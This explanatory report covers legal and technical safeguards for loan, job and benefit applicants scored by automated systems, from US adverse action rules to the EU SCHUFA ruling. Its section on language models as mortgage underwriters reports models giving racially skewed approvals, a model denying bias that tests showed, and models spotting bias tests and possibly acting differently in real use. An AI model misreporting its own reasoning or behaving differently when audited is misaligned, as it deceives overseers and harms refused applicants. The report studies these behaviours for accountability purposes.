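# Safeguards for People Whom AI Systems Judge Before Any Relationship Exists

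## What happens when a system judges an applicant

Employers, landlords, lenders, welfare offices and immigration authorities use software to score, rank or sort applicants. An applicant is a person who asks for a job, home, loan, benefit or visa and does not yet have a contract or status with the decision-maker. Some of this software checks a form against fixed rules, and some produces a risk score, a number or grade that predicts how an applicant will behave, such as whether they will repay a loan or overstay a visa. The decision-maker often buys the score or ranking from a vendor, a company that supplies screening software to many decision-makers.

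Nobody has a reliable count of how many decision-makers work this way. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) cites a 2021 survey in which 94% of employers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany used an automated tool to filter or rank applicants. It also cites a 2020 survey in which 39% of human resources executives reported using predictive analytics. The two figures measure different things, because a filter that drops every application without a driving licence is automated but makes no predictions.

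### From form to refusal

The hiring vendor pymetrics gave its records to outside researchers, so its process is unusually well documented from application to rejection. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games on the vendor's platform, designed to measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks.

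By then pymetrics had built a model for the position. At least 50 of the employer's current staff in the role had played the games, and pymetrics used their results as examples of suitable applicants and random profiles from its database as examples of unsuitable ones. The employer influenced the model mainly by choosing those staff. The model gave each new applicant a score between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 meant "recommend" and a score below it "do not recommend", though some employers preferred results in three colours or five tiers.

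After the vendor makes its recommendation, the employer decides whom to interview. Recruiters may consider any applicant, but each position drew 2,404 applications on average, and Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend", the result for 41.8% of applications, as equivalent to a refusal. This is an inference, because their data include the vendor's recommendations but not the employers' final choices. It is also weaker for small pools of applicants, since they cite earlier work in which recruiters with fewer applications short-listed 18% to 31% of the people in the bottom half of a ranking.

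The applicant then receives a letter or hears nothing. If they write back to ask why, the question goes to the employer, which can explain the score only as far as it understands another company's product.

Other decision-makers arrange the stages differently. A lender can buy a file on the applicant's past debts instead of setting a test. Welfare offices and visa authorities may use triage, in which software sorts applications into queues for different amounts or kinds of scrutiny and an official decides each case. Triage does not itself reject anyone, but an applicant in the strict queue may face longer waits and more questions. Officials may also follow the software when their own judgement should overrule it, a tendency researchers call automation bias.

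When one vendor serves many decision-makers, the same data can count against a person several times. pymetrics stored each applicant's game results and reused them for any further position within 330 days, and 42 of its models served more than one company. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received "do not recommend" from all four. At the average refusal rate of 41.8%, four independent judgements would all go against an applicant about 3% of the time (0.418⁴ ≈ 0.03). Bommasani and colleagues repeated the comparison using each position's own refusal rate and found more across-the-board refusals than independent judgements would produce, whatever the number of applications. They found no such excess in an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. That experiment covered only entry-level jobs in one country, so the contrast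 suggests but doesn't prove that the shared vendor was the cause.

To see whether these applicants could have succeeded elsewhere, the researchers had pymetrics score a random sample of 939 people against 495 of its models. Each person was recommended by at least 52 models. But applicants who kept to the kinds of position that people like them apply for would need about 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the judgements were independent.

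### What an applicant lacks

Refusing an applicant rarely breaks a promise, because nobody has made them one. A bank customer who loses an overdraft, by contrast, can point to the terms of a contract. An employee who misses a promotion also has a contract, and usually a personnel department and colleagues whose treatment they can compare with their own. Complaints procedures tend to serve existing customers or staff, and an applicant may find nobody whose job is to answer.

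Many applicants also do not know that software played any part, so they have no reason to ask for a review. Someone who uploads a CV or fills in a rental form often cannot tell whether a program ranked it. The people who played pymetrics's games at least knew that somebody was testing them, but they could hardly have known that two employers were using the same model. As Bommasani and colleagues observe, they might reasonably have expected two separate chances.

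Evidence about other people is even harder to get. Discrimination usually becomes visible only when someone compares many applicants, and each applicant sees only their own result. Bommasani and colleagues could compare millions because the vendor agreed to supply the data, under non-disclosure terms and for a limited period. Visa applicants often live outside the country whose officials decide their case, so they must also look for a lawyer there from abroad.

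### Selective labels

Decision-makers also lack information, because they don't observe how the applicants they refuse would have turned out. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications, accepts 200, and later sees 20 of those borrowers default. It knows that the other 180 repaid, but it has no comparable information about the 800 people it refused, who had no loan to repay or default on. Researchers call this gap selective labels. *The Selective Labels Problem* describes it in bail decisions, where a court learns whether a defendant will miss a hearing only if the judge orders release.

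The lender's records therefore show a loss when a borrower defaults, but they don't show which rejected applicants would have repaid. The lender can't find its wrongful refusals when it uses those records to check its model. If it then builds its next model from the same 200 borrowers, that information will still be missing.

The lender cannot tell from its records how many of the 800 refused applicants would have repaid. It could be all of them or none, so the default rate among all 1,000 applicants could be anywhere between 2% and 82%. Narrowing that range requires an assumption from outside the data. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) limits how far the odds of default among refused people can differ from the odds among accepted people with the same characteristics. Suppose that limit is a factor of two and, for simplicity, that all the applicants look alike on paper. The accepted borrowers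 defaulted at odds of 1 to 9, so the default rate among the refused must lie between 5.3% and 18.2%, and between about 655 and 758 of them would have repaid. The lender cannot confirm the factor of two from its files. The real numbers can be far larger. In the 2012 records of the US lender LendingClub that Mansouri uses, 390,644 applications led to 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 defaulted, and the other 337,277 applications have no outcome.

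Selective labels also make a model look better than it is, because the lender tests it on people whom an earlier model already picked as safe. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues simulated such a lender in *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024). The estimated share of approved loans that would go bad was about 1.4% when they tested the model on accepted applicants, but about 21% on a sample that represented everyone who applies. The distortion was much smaller in their data from a real micro-lender, where testing on accepted applicants misjudged the bad-loan rate by about 3.6 percentage points.

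They could measure that error because the lender had approved some loans at random, which is the most direct way to close the gap but expensive. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) reports that Kreditech, a German lender, granted 1,967 loans without scoring the customers, who then defaulted 1.7 times as often as applicants it had accepted in the usual way. The scoring therefore kept out some bad risks, but few decision-makers have a sample that would let them check this.

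In hiring, missing data most affects groups that an employer has seldom interviewed. Li and colleagues compared recruiters' interview choices with those of two models at a Fortune 500 firm, which learned how well applicants did only if it interviewed them. A standard model, which favoured applicants who resembled past successes, would have cut the Black and Hispanic share of interviewees from 9.4% to 4.2%. A second model, which gave extra credit to applicants it was most uncertain about, would have raised the share to 24.3%. They estimated that the firm would have hired 32% of the standard model's picks and 27% of the second model's, compared with 10% of the recruiters'. For people the firm never interviewed, these estimates are based on the results of similar people it did interview. The hiring rates also depend on the firm's own judgement of whom to offer a job.

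### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

Comparing acceptance rates between groups avoids the problem of missing outcomes. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that comparing outcomes among accepted people misses any disparity among the refused, whereas acceptance rates cover everyone who applied. Acceptance rates are the basic data for assessing disparate impact, the legal term for the effect of a rule or tool that appears neutral but disadvantages a protected group, such as a racial minority, without sufficient justification.

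The usual measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If screening software passes 60 of 200 men and 40 of 200 women, the rates are 30% and 20%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.67. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces federal law against workplace discrimination. Its 1978 guidelines generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of disparate impact, which they call adverse impact (EEOC, 2024).

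The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb. A smaller gap can count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on only a few people. In the example, the standard test for a difference between two proportions gives a z-value of 2.3, above the usual cut-off of 1.96, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 6 of 20 men and 4 of 20 women, the ratio is still 0.67, but the z-value falls to 0.7 and chance could easily explain the gap. Even when the ratio is low, the guidelines let an employer keep using a procedure if a proper study shows that it relates to job performance, though the employer should prefer an equally good procedure with less impact if one exists.

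The ratio also depends on how applications are grouped. Across all the pymetrics data, the models recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. When Bommasani and colleagues examined positions separately, they found disparate impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the 772 positions with enough data. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. The true figures are probably higher, because most applicants did not state their race and the researchers had to leave out positions where fewer than 30 did.

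The federal guidelines behind the rule may soon be repealed. In June 2026 the US Justice Department told the EEOC that they violate the Constitution by pushing employers towards racial discrimination. Former agency leaders replied that many years of Supreme Court decisions contradict this view, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell. The National Law Review reports that a federal agenda projected final action on a repeal in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. By October the proposal had reached the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Disparate impact claims would still be available after a repeal, because Congress wrote disparate impact into the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) explains that it remains law unless Congress amends the statute or the Supreme Court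 overrules its precedents.

### Wrongful flags

Fraud checks select people for something they do not want, so they call for a different measure, the wrongful flag rate. This is the share of applicants with nothing wrong in their file whom a system still marks for investigation. If 900 of 1,000 benefit claims are in order and the software flags 90 of those 900, the rate is 10%. Selective labels are a problem again, because a welfare office learns whether a claim is in order only by investigating it. To estimate the rate, the office has to investigate a random sample that includes claims the software did not flag.

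Fairness measures can conflict because groups differ in how many faulty files they contain. Suppose a system flags 30 of 100 files in each of two groups and catches every faulty file, 10 in the first group and 30 in the second. The flag rates are equal, but the system wrongly flags 22% of the sound files in the first group and none in the second. If the office corrects this by flagging only the faulty files, the flag rates become 10% and 30%.

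### The safeguards

Laws and lawsuits offer applicants six main kinds of protection, and these differ in who has to act first.

| Safeguard | What it provides | Who sets it in motion |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The decision-maker tells applicants that it uses, or has used, an automated system on them | The decision-maker, where a law requires it |
| Reasons | A statement of why the application failed | The decision-maker, or the applicant by asking |
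| Correction | The chance to put right wrong data | The applicant |
| Human review | A fresh look by a person with the authority, time and information to change the result | Usually the applicant |
| Outside audit | An independent test of the system, such as a bias audit, which compares results between groups | A regulator, a legal duty or the decision-maker |
| Liability in court | Compensation, or an order to change the practice | An applicant who sues, or a public authority |

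Correction and human review, the two ways to contest a decision, depend on notice and reasons, the safeguards above them in the table. An applicant who receives no notice will not ask for reasons, and one who receives no reasons cannot tell which data to correct. Even where a law requires notice and reasons to be given automatically, they help only the applicants who act on them.

An outside audit protects applicants who never complain, but it does not reopen individual refusals. An audit that looks only at selection rates also cannot show how many rejected applicants should have been accepted. Lawsuits depend on someone learning enough about the system to sue, but in a class action one named applicant can win a settlement for thousands of others who never complained.

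## The duty of US lenders to explain a refusal

US credit law has given refused applicants two of these safeguards, correction and reasons, since the 1970s. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 lets them find and correct errors in the data that lenders use. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 forbids discrimination in lending, and in 1976 Congress amended it to require lenders to explain why they refused an application. Both laws protect applicants who have no contract with the lender, whether a loan officer or a model made the decision.

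### What the lender must send

Regulation B, the federal rule that implements ECOA, gives a lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If the lender refuses, it must send a notice of "adverse action", the legal term for a refusal and some other unfavorable decisions. The notice must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them within 60 days. The lender cannot say only that the applicant's score was too low or that the lender's internal policies ruled them out. According to the official commentary on the rule, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

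The notice does not have to mention software. The lender also does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. "Length of credit history" is a sufficient reason, even if the applicant cannot tell how long a history the lender wanted. Regulation B does not require lenders to give reasons to people who accept a counteroffer, such as a loan at a higher rate, although the FCRA usually entitles them to a separate notice if a credit report led to the worse terms.

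The FCRA deals with the data behind the decision. If a credit report contributed to the refusal, the lender must name the agency that supplied it and disclose any credit score it used. It must also tell applicants that they can get a free copy of the report within 60 days and dispute errors in it. The agency then generally has 30 days to investigate, and it must correct or delete whatever it cannot verify. (The act also covers reports on job seekers, and a pending lawsuit against the vendor Eightfold asks whether a hiring score is such a report.)

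Credit reports contain errors often enough for this right to matter. In a study that the Federal Trade Commission reported to Congress in 2012, 1,001 consumers checked their credit reports with a researcher's help, and about 5% found errors whose correction moved them into a better risk category. Correcting the file does not reopen the refused application, so the applicant has to apply again, and neither law requires the lender to have a person review the case.

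### Complex models and the withdrawn circulars

Regulation B dates from a time when lenders used loan officers or simple scorecards, which award points for a handful of factors. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the rule, addressed newer models in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). It took the position that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand its own model is not a defence.

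A second circular, in 2023, covered the sample forms attached to the rule, which contain a checklist of common reasons for refusal. The CFPB warned lenders not to tick the nearest reason when none fitted. For example, if an algorithm rejected someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an acceptable reason.

CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars among the 67 documents that the bureau withdrew on 12 May 2025. The bureau wanted to cut compliance burdens, reduce overlap with other agencies and remove guidance that it thought went beyond the law, according to Mondaq's *CFPB Withdraws Dozens of Guidance Documents as Part of Deregulatory Push*. The bureau also said the withdrawal was "not necessarily final", as America's Credit Unions reported in *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*.

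The duty survives the circulars' withdrawal because it comes from the statute and Regulation B, neither of which exempts models that are hard to interpret. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, notes in *Federal Agency Interpretation* that the withdrawal notice does not question the content of any of the documents. Lawyers for refused applicants can therefore still use the circulars' reasoning in court, but they no longer have the bureau's public commitment to enforce it.

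### Drawing reasons from a model

Software that explains a model's decisions usually works in one of two ways. A feature attribution divides the gap between the applicant's score and a benchmark among the model's factors. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to approval, such as "with an income $16,000 higher you would have been accepted".

Suppose a lender uses a scorecard with a pass mark of 100, and an applicant scores 92.

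| Factor | Applicant | Applicant's points | Average points of people just above the pass mark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 2 years | 20 | 30 | −10 |
| Payment record | One late payment last year | 22 | 30 | −8 |
| Share of card limit in use | 80% | 19 | 25 | −6 |
| Income | $60,000 | 31 | 17 | +14 |
| Total | | 92 | 102 | −10 |

If the notice gives two reasons, the attribution method selects length of credit history and payment record, where the applicant lost the most points. Both reasons are true, but the applicant can only wait for them to improve. A counterfactual explanation could instead describe card use. If the applicant cut it from 80% to 20% of the limit, that factor would earn 28 points, bringing the total to 101, which would pass. This explanation is equally true, and someone with savings could act on it within weeks.

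A counterfactual explanation tells an applicant what change would have led to approval, but it isn't always useful. If each extra $2,000 of income earns one point, an applicant who is 8 points short needs $16,000 more income, which most people cannot arrange. A computer can find many such changes, so somebody has to decide which ones are realistic.

The benchmark a lender chooses also affects the reasons it gives. Suppose the lender compares the same applicant with its strongest customers, who average 31 points for credit history, 30 for payment record and 32 for card use. The applicant now loses most on card use (13 points) and then on credit history (11), so payment record drops off a two-reason notice. Shanklin and colleagues found a similar benchmark in a US bank's proposed procedure, where the worked example used a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each factor. They argue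 for a benchmark close to the approval line, because applicants want to know why they were not approved. The first example in the official commentary also uses people at or slightly above the pass mark as the benchmark.

Machine-learning models add another difficulty because their factors interact. The bank's procedure handles this with Shapley values. It starts from an approved profile, switches the factors one by one to the applicant's values, records how much each switch raises the predicted risk, and averages the results over every possible order of switches.

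In an example by Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high card use together raise an applicant's risk by 4 units, but neither raises it alone. Late payments and recent credit applications independently add 3 and 2.5 units. The Shapley method splits the joint effect equally, giving credit history and card use 2 units each, so a refusal notice that lists two reasons names late payments and recent applications. Yet correcting the card figure alone would remove 4 units, more than correcting either named factor. If the credit agency had recorded the card balance wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it, and the right to dispute errors would be of little use.

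Testing each factor on its own does not solve the problem. If a model imposes a penalty when either of two factors is bad, and both are, changing one leaves the penalty in place and neither seems to matter. Regulation B requires the actual principal reasons but does not specify how to rank factors that work together. Two lenders using the same model could therefore send the same applicant different reasons and each defend its choice. (European applicants have a separate right to an explanation under data protection law.)

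### Whether applicants can act on the advice

Researchers define recourse as an applicant's ability to reverse a decision by changing something within their control. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2019) presents a method for finding it. The user first marks which factors a person can change and in which direction, since an applicant can't become younger or erase an accurately recorded default. The method then searches for the easiest combination of changes that would lead to approval. It can also prove that no such combination exists, which would let a lender or regulator count the applicants for whom no advice would help.

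Even good advice depends on assumptions. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020), Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan point out that a change in a factor does not always correspond to a single action, and that one action can change several factors. The applicant in the example might pay off the card with savings and then lose points if the lender also scores savings. They also note that such explanations depend on the model staying the same.

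Lenders regularly update their models. If the lender raises its pass mark to 104 while the applicant is paying off the card, the applicant will be refused again with a new total of 101, despite having done exactly what the lender suggested. Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju studied this in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020), using data that changed over time, between places or after corrections. In all three cases, updating the model could invalidate the advice. They also proved a trade-off between advice that is easy to follow and advice that lasts, because the easiest change takes the applicant only just past the pass mark. A lender could promise to honour its advice for a year, but Regulation B does not require it to.

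Lenders also have reasons to be cautious about giving advice. Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven show in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (2024) that advice can increase the number of wrong decisions, because it moves people into the range where the model is least certain. An applicant who pays off a card for one month may gain points without becoming more likely to repay. These studies used mathematical analysis and existing datasets, and none followed real refused applicants to see whether they took the advice or later obtained credit.

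### The Earnest settlement

In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general settled with Earnest, a student loan company that used models to approve and price loans. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* contains allegations that give a rare view of how a lender produced its notices. Earnest denied the allegations and did not admit breaking the law, and no court ruled on them.

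When Earnest's staff refused an application by hand, they chose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. Some versions of the menu left out educational factors that the models used, such as the applicant's degree type and the rank of their school. If the real reason was missing, staff picked another one. Earnest later introduced a model to generate reasons, but it sometimes failed to produce a specific one. In those cases, staff had to work out why the lending model had refused the person, without any information about how it had reached its result.

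One educational factor was the Cohort Default Rate, the average rate at which borrowers from a college default on their loans. Earnest used it in its refinancing model until September 2017. According to the attorney general, it penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, and Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact. A refusal notice whose list of possible reasons omitted this rate could not have shown applicants that it had lowered their score. Until June 2023 Earnest also automatically refused anyone without at least a green card, before considering whether they could repay.

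Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million, to stop using the default rate and school rank, and to end the automatic refusals. It must use interpretable models, check the accuracy of the reasons on each notice, and test its models for discrimination every year. It must keep records of each decision for four years and report to the state. The settlement does not require Earnest to reopen past refusals or send corrected reasons. The attorney general may spend the money on consumers but does not have to.

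### Language models as mortgage underwriters

Some lenders may start using general-purpose language models, whose decisions are harder to explain because the models have no fixed list of factors. Researchers have tested these models by giving them pairs of loan applications that are identical except for a sign of the applicant's race.

The best-known of these experiments is *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, April 2024). The researchers took 1,000 real mortgage applications and made six versions of each, labelling the applicant Black or white and giving a credit score of 640, 715 or 790. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants, about the same effect as lowering the credit score by 120 points. It also suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher, and both gaps were wider for applicants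 with lower scores. Seven other models of the time also suggested higher rates for Black applicants, although two of the larger ones showed no clear gap in approvals. When the researchers replaced the label with names that most people associate with one race, GPT-4 Turbo's gaps fell to 1.3 and 0.10 percentage points.

Adding an instruction to "use no bias" closed the approval gap and cut the interest rate gap by about 60%. That may not work in practice. *AgentFairBench* (2026) cites a hiring experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which similar instructions stopped working once the prompt included realistic detail.

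Newer models do better on this kind of test. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five current models, covering hiring, lending and emergency medicine. They used 12 basic profiles in each field and tested each profile with 40 names. None of their 36 planned comparisons between white applicants and other groups showed a reliable difference, but their ranking test in lending was too imprecise to rule out a small penalty. Being first on the list helped a candidate about as much as any name did. The models usually recognised the more obvious tests as checks for bias, so they may not behave the same way in real use.

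Equal results can also depend on the exact instructions. *Fair Outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), a preliminary draft by two Bank of England staff writing in their own names, tested Google's Gemma 3 model on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The model approved 27.27% of applicants with typically white names and 27.13% of those with typically Black names. The researchers then had another model search for instructions that would create a gap without mentioning race. The most effective instructions favoured applicants whose name and region suggested "social credibility", and approval rates on 500 new pairs were 37.6% and 10.0% respectively. The least effective of the four reported sets created a gap of under two points. An audit therefore covers only the instructions it tested, and a lender that changes its instructions needs a new audit.

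A lender cannot reliably learn the reasons for a refusal by asking the model. When Bowen and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo whether it would discriminate in evaluating loans, it replied that it relied on objective criteria, but their experiment contradicted this. A lender that copied such an answer into an adverse action notice would risk giving a false reason.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

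Applicants see only their own results, so finding differences between groups has mainly been a job for regulators. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The order's rationale was that the threat of liability pushes businesses to consider race, and the Justice Department later made a similar argument about the EEOC guidelines.

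The CFPB's 2026 rule amending Regulation B did not change lenders' duty to send adverse action notices. The CFPB proposed the rule in November 2025 and published the final version on 22 April 2026. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, but adopted the rule as proposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. It deletes the "effects test", Regulation B's term for disparate impact, narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.

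The government's main argument rests on the wording of ECOA, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics. The CFPB concluded that this phrase does not refer to an action's effects, as KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) explains. The bureau also noted that the Supreme Court has never held that every anti-discrimination law allows disparate-impact claims, according to Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* (2026).

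NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) argues that the rule destroys the bureau's fair lending enforcement and substantially weakens the protection against discouragement. Opponents can also point to a 1976 Senate committee report that advised courts to follow employment cases that had accepted evidence of unequal effects. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) describes the outcome in court as uncertain. Since 2024, federal judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Home loan applicants can still use the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in 2015.

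Outsiders will struggle to do the regulators' work. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) examined loan prices at a financial technology company whose model appeared neutral. Among borrowers with the same actual risk, women paid higher rates than men on average, while Black borrowers paid lower rates than other groups. The researchers had to estimate each borrower's race and gender because US law bars lenders from collecting this information except for mortgages. They also had to leave out refused applicants, so their audit covers only people who received loans.

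States can still act. Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* (2025) describes the Earnest case as part of a rise in state enforcement while federal agencies pull back. Massachusetts based its claim about the Cohort Default Rate partly on ECOA, and the new federal rule undermines that basis. But the state also alleged that using the rate was an unfair practice under its own consumer protection law, which the CFPB cannot change. The claims about inaccurate notices did not depend on disparate impact.

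## SCHUFA and the European rule against purely automated decisions

US lenders must give a refused applicant reasons whether a loan officer or a model made the decision. European data protection law instead ties its strongest rights to solely automated decisions, in which no person plays a meaningful part. The rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018. It is fairly easy to apply when the same company scores and refuses an applicant. But many lenders buy their scores, and then the lender and the scoring agency can each say the other is responsible for the decision. A German loan applicant, identified in court papers as OQ, spent years trying to overcome this problem.

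### Two companies and no explanation

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private German credit agency. SCHUFA scores how likely a person is to repay by assigning them to a group with similar characteristics and assuming they will behave as the group did.

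OQ asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method. It withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and said that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

In October 2018 OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected it in June 2020. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which saw a gap in the law. If the bank alone had made a decision, SCHUFA did not have to explain it to OQ. The bank did have to, but could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court therefore asked the CJEU, which interprets EU law for national courts, whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

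### How Article 22 works

Article 22 gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's introduction gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human intervention.

Article 22 of the GDPR is worded as a right, but the CJEU reads it as a prohibition, which organisations must obey even if nobody objects. This matters for applicants who never learn that software rejected them. Someone still has to discover a breach, usually a data protection authority or a person who complains to one.

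The prohibition has three exceptions.

| When a solely automated decision is allowed | Example | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| It is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person | A lender decides on an online loan application | The person can obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision |
| EU or national law authorises it | A tax office checks returns for fraud | The law itself must contain safeguards, including at least the same three rights |
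| The person has given explicit consent | An applicant agrees to a computer decision | The same three rights |

The contract exception is relevant to most applicants, since anyone who asks for a loan, a job or a flat is trying to enter into a contract. The protection they get from the prohibition therefore depends on what counts as "necessary". European data protection authorities interpret the word narrowly in guidelines they adopted in 2018, so saving money is not enough if a less intrusive method would work. They accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to draw up a shortlist, but an employer with 60 would struggle to make that argument.

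An authority that wants to automate refusals of welfare or visas normally needs a law that allows it, because the applicants are not asking for a contract. Consent is a weak basis for any applicant, because it counts only if the person gives it freely, and someone who needs a home or a loan may have little choice.

The right to human intervention is a right to ask for human review. The 2018 guidelines require the reviewer to consider all the relevant data, including anything the applicant adds. (The United Kingdom has since replaced its own version of Article 22.)

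### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 applied to SCHUFA only if the score was a decision, came solely from automated processing, and significantly affected OQ. The parties agreed that SCHUFA's software profiled people automatically. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the CJEU held that the word is broad enough to include the result of a credit calculation.

The effect on OQ depended on what lenders did with the score. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases where the score is too low. On 7 December 2023 the CJEU ruled that calculating such a score is an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. It also described the score as playing a "determining role".

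The judges did not say how strong the influence must be. Suppose one bank refuses 97% of applicants who score below its pass mark and 30% of those above it. Applicants with good scores can still be refused because of their income or other debts, but a low score almost always leads to refusal, which matches the Wiesbaden court's finding. A second bank refuses 55% of applicants below the mark and 30% of those above it. Its staff clearly take account of the score, but lawyers could dispute whether they draw strongly on it.

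The test concerns how much weight the score carries in the decision, so a bank employee's signature on the refusal does not by itself exempt the agency. The CJEU justified this by pointing to the gap that the Wiesbaden court had described. If the score were only a preparatory step, companies could avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them, and applicants could not get an explanation from either the agency or the bank.

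The same reasoning could apply to other kinds of vendor. On the day of the ruling, the Hamburg data protection commissioner pointed to AI systems that prepare decisions much as credit agencies do, according to DataGuidance's *HmbBfDI discusses impact of CJEU's credit scoring decision on AI*. If an employer almost never interviews people whom a vendor's model has marked "do not recommend", that mark might itself count as a decision.

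The CJEU did not decide whether SCHUFA had broken the law. That depended on whether an exception applied, and the Wiesbaden court was considering only the one for national legislation. Section 31 of Germany's data protection act lets companies use scores if a recognised statistical method produced them and they do not rely exclusively on addresses. The Wiesbaden judges doubted that this was enough, because the section covers only the use of scores, not their creation. The CJEU left the question to them, but said that a national law cannot authorise scoring that breaks the GDPR's general rules, such as those on accuracy and fairness. If Section 31 did not qualify for the exception, SCHUFA would be scoring people without a legal basis.

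### A refusal over ten euros a month

The ruling in OQ's case established that an agency may owe an explanation, but not what the explanation must contain. That question arose in Austria when a mobile phone company refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she could not afford it (CJEU, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, 2025).

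The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic behind the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that the logic was a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK little more than that it gave certain social and demographic data about her equal weight. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, then decided that the agency had done enough, although the agency had supplied nothing further. CK challenged that decision in court.

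The administrative court in Vienna appointed an expert to say what the agency should disclose. The expert listed:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value the agency had given her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value
- scores calculated under the same rule during the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer

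The court had reason to want a check, because the information CK received indicated that her credit standing was very good, yet she had lost a €10 contract because of the agency's actual assessment.

On 27 February 2025 the CJEU confirmed that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation. The agency must describe, concisely and understandably, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Neither a formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard, because most people could not understand them. The model's complexity does not excuse the agency from explaining it. The US consumer bureau took a similar position on lenders' refusal notices in a circular that it later withdrew.

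The CJEU suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. Suppose a phone company requires 60 points, and a woman scores 54 but would have scored 63 with an address in the next district. She will not move house for a phone contract, but she can use the information to contest the refusal by arguing that her street is weak evidence of whether she pays her bills. The CJEU described helping people contest decisions as the main purpose of the explanation, because they cannot express a view on a decision or challenge it unless they understand the reasons.

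If the Vienna court confirmed that CK's actual profile differed from the one she had received, she was also entitled to see the actual profile and to learn how the agency had arrived at it.

### Trade secrets

The expert's list included other people's scores and information the agency regarded as confidential. Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule, because someone has to weigh the interests in each case.

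An agency that wants to keep part of an explanation secret must now give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the applicant may see. This stops the agency from judging its own claim to secrecy. The authority or court can also check whether the explanation is true, even if the applicant never sees the formula, but only if it has staff who can understand the model.

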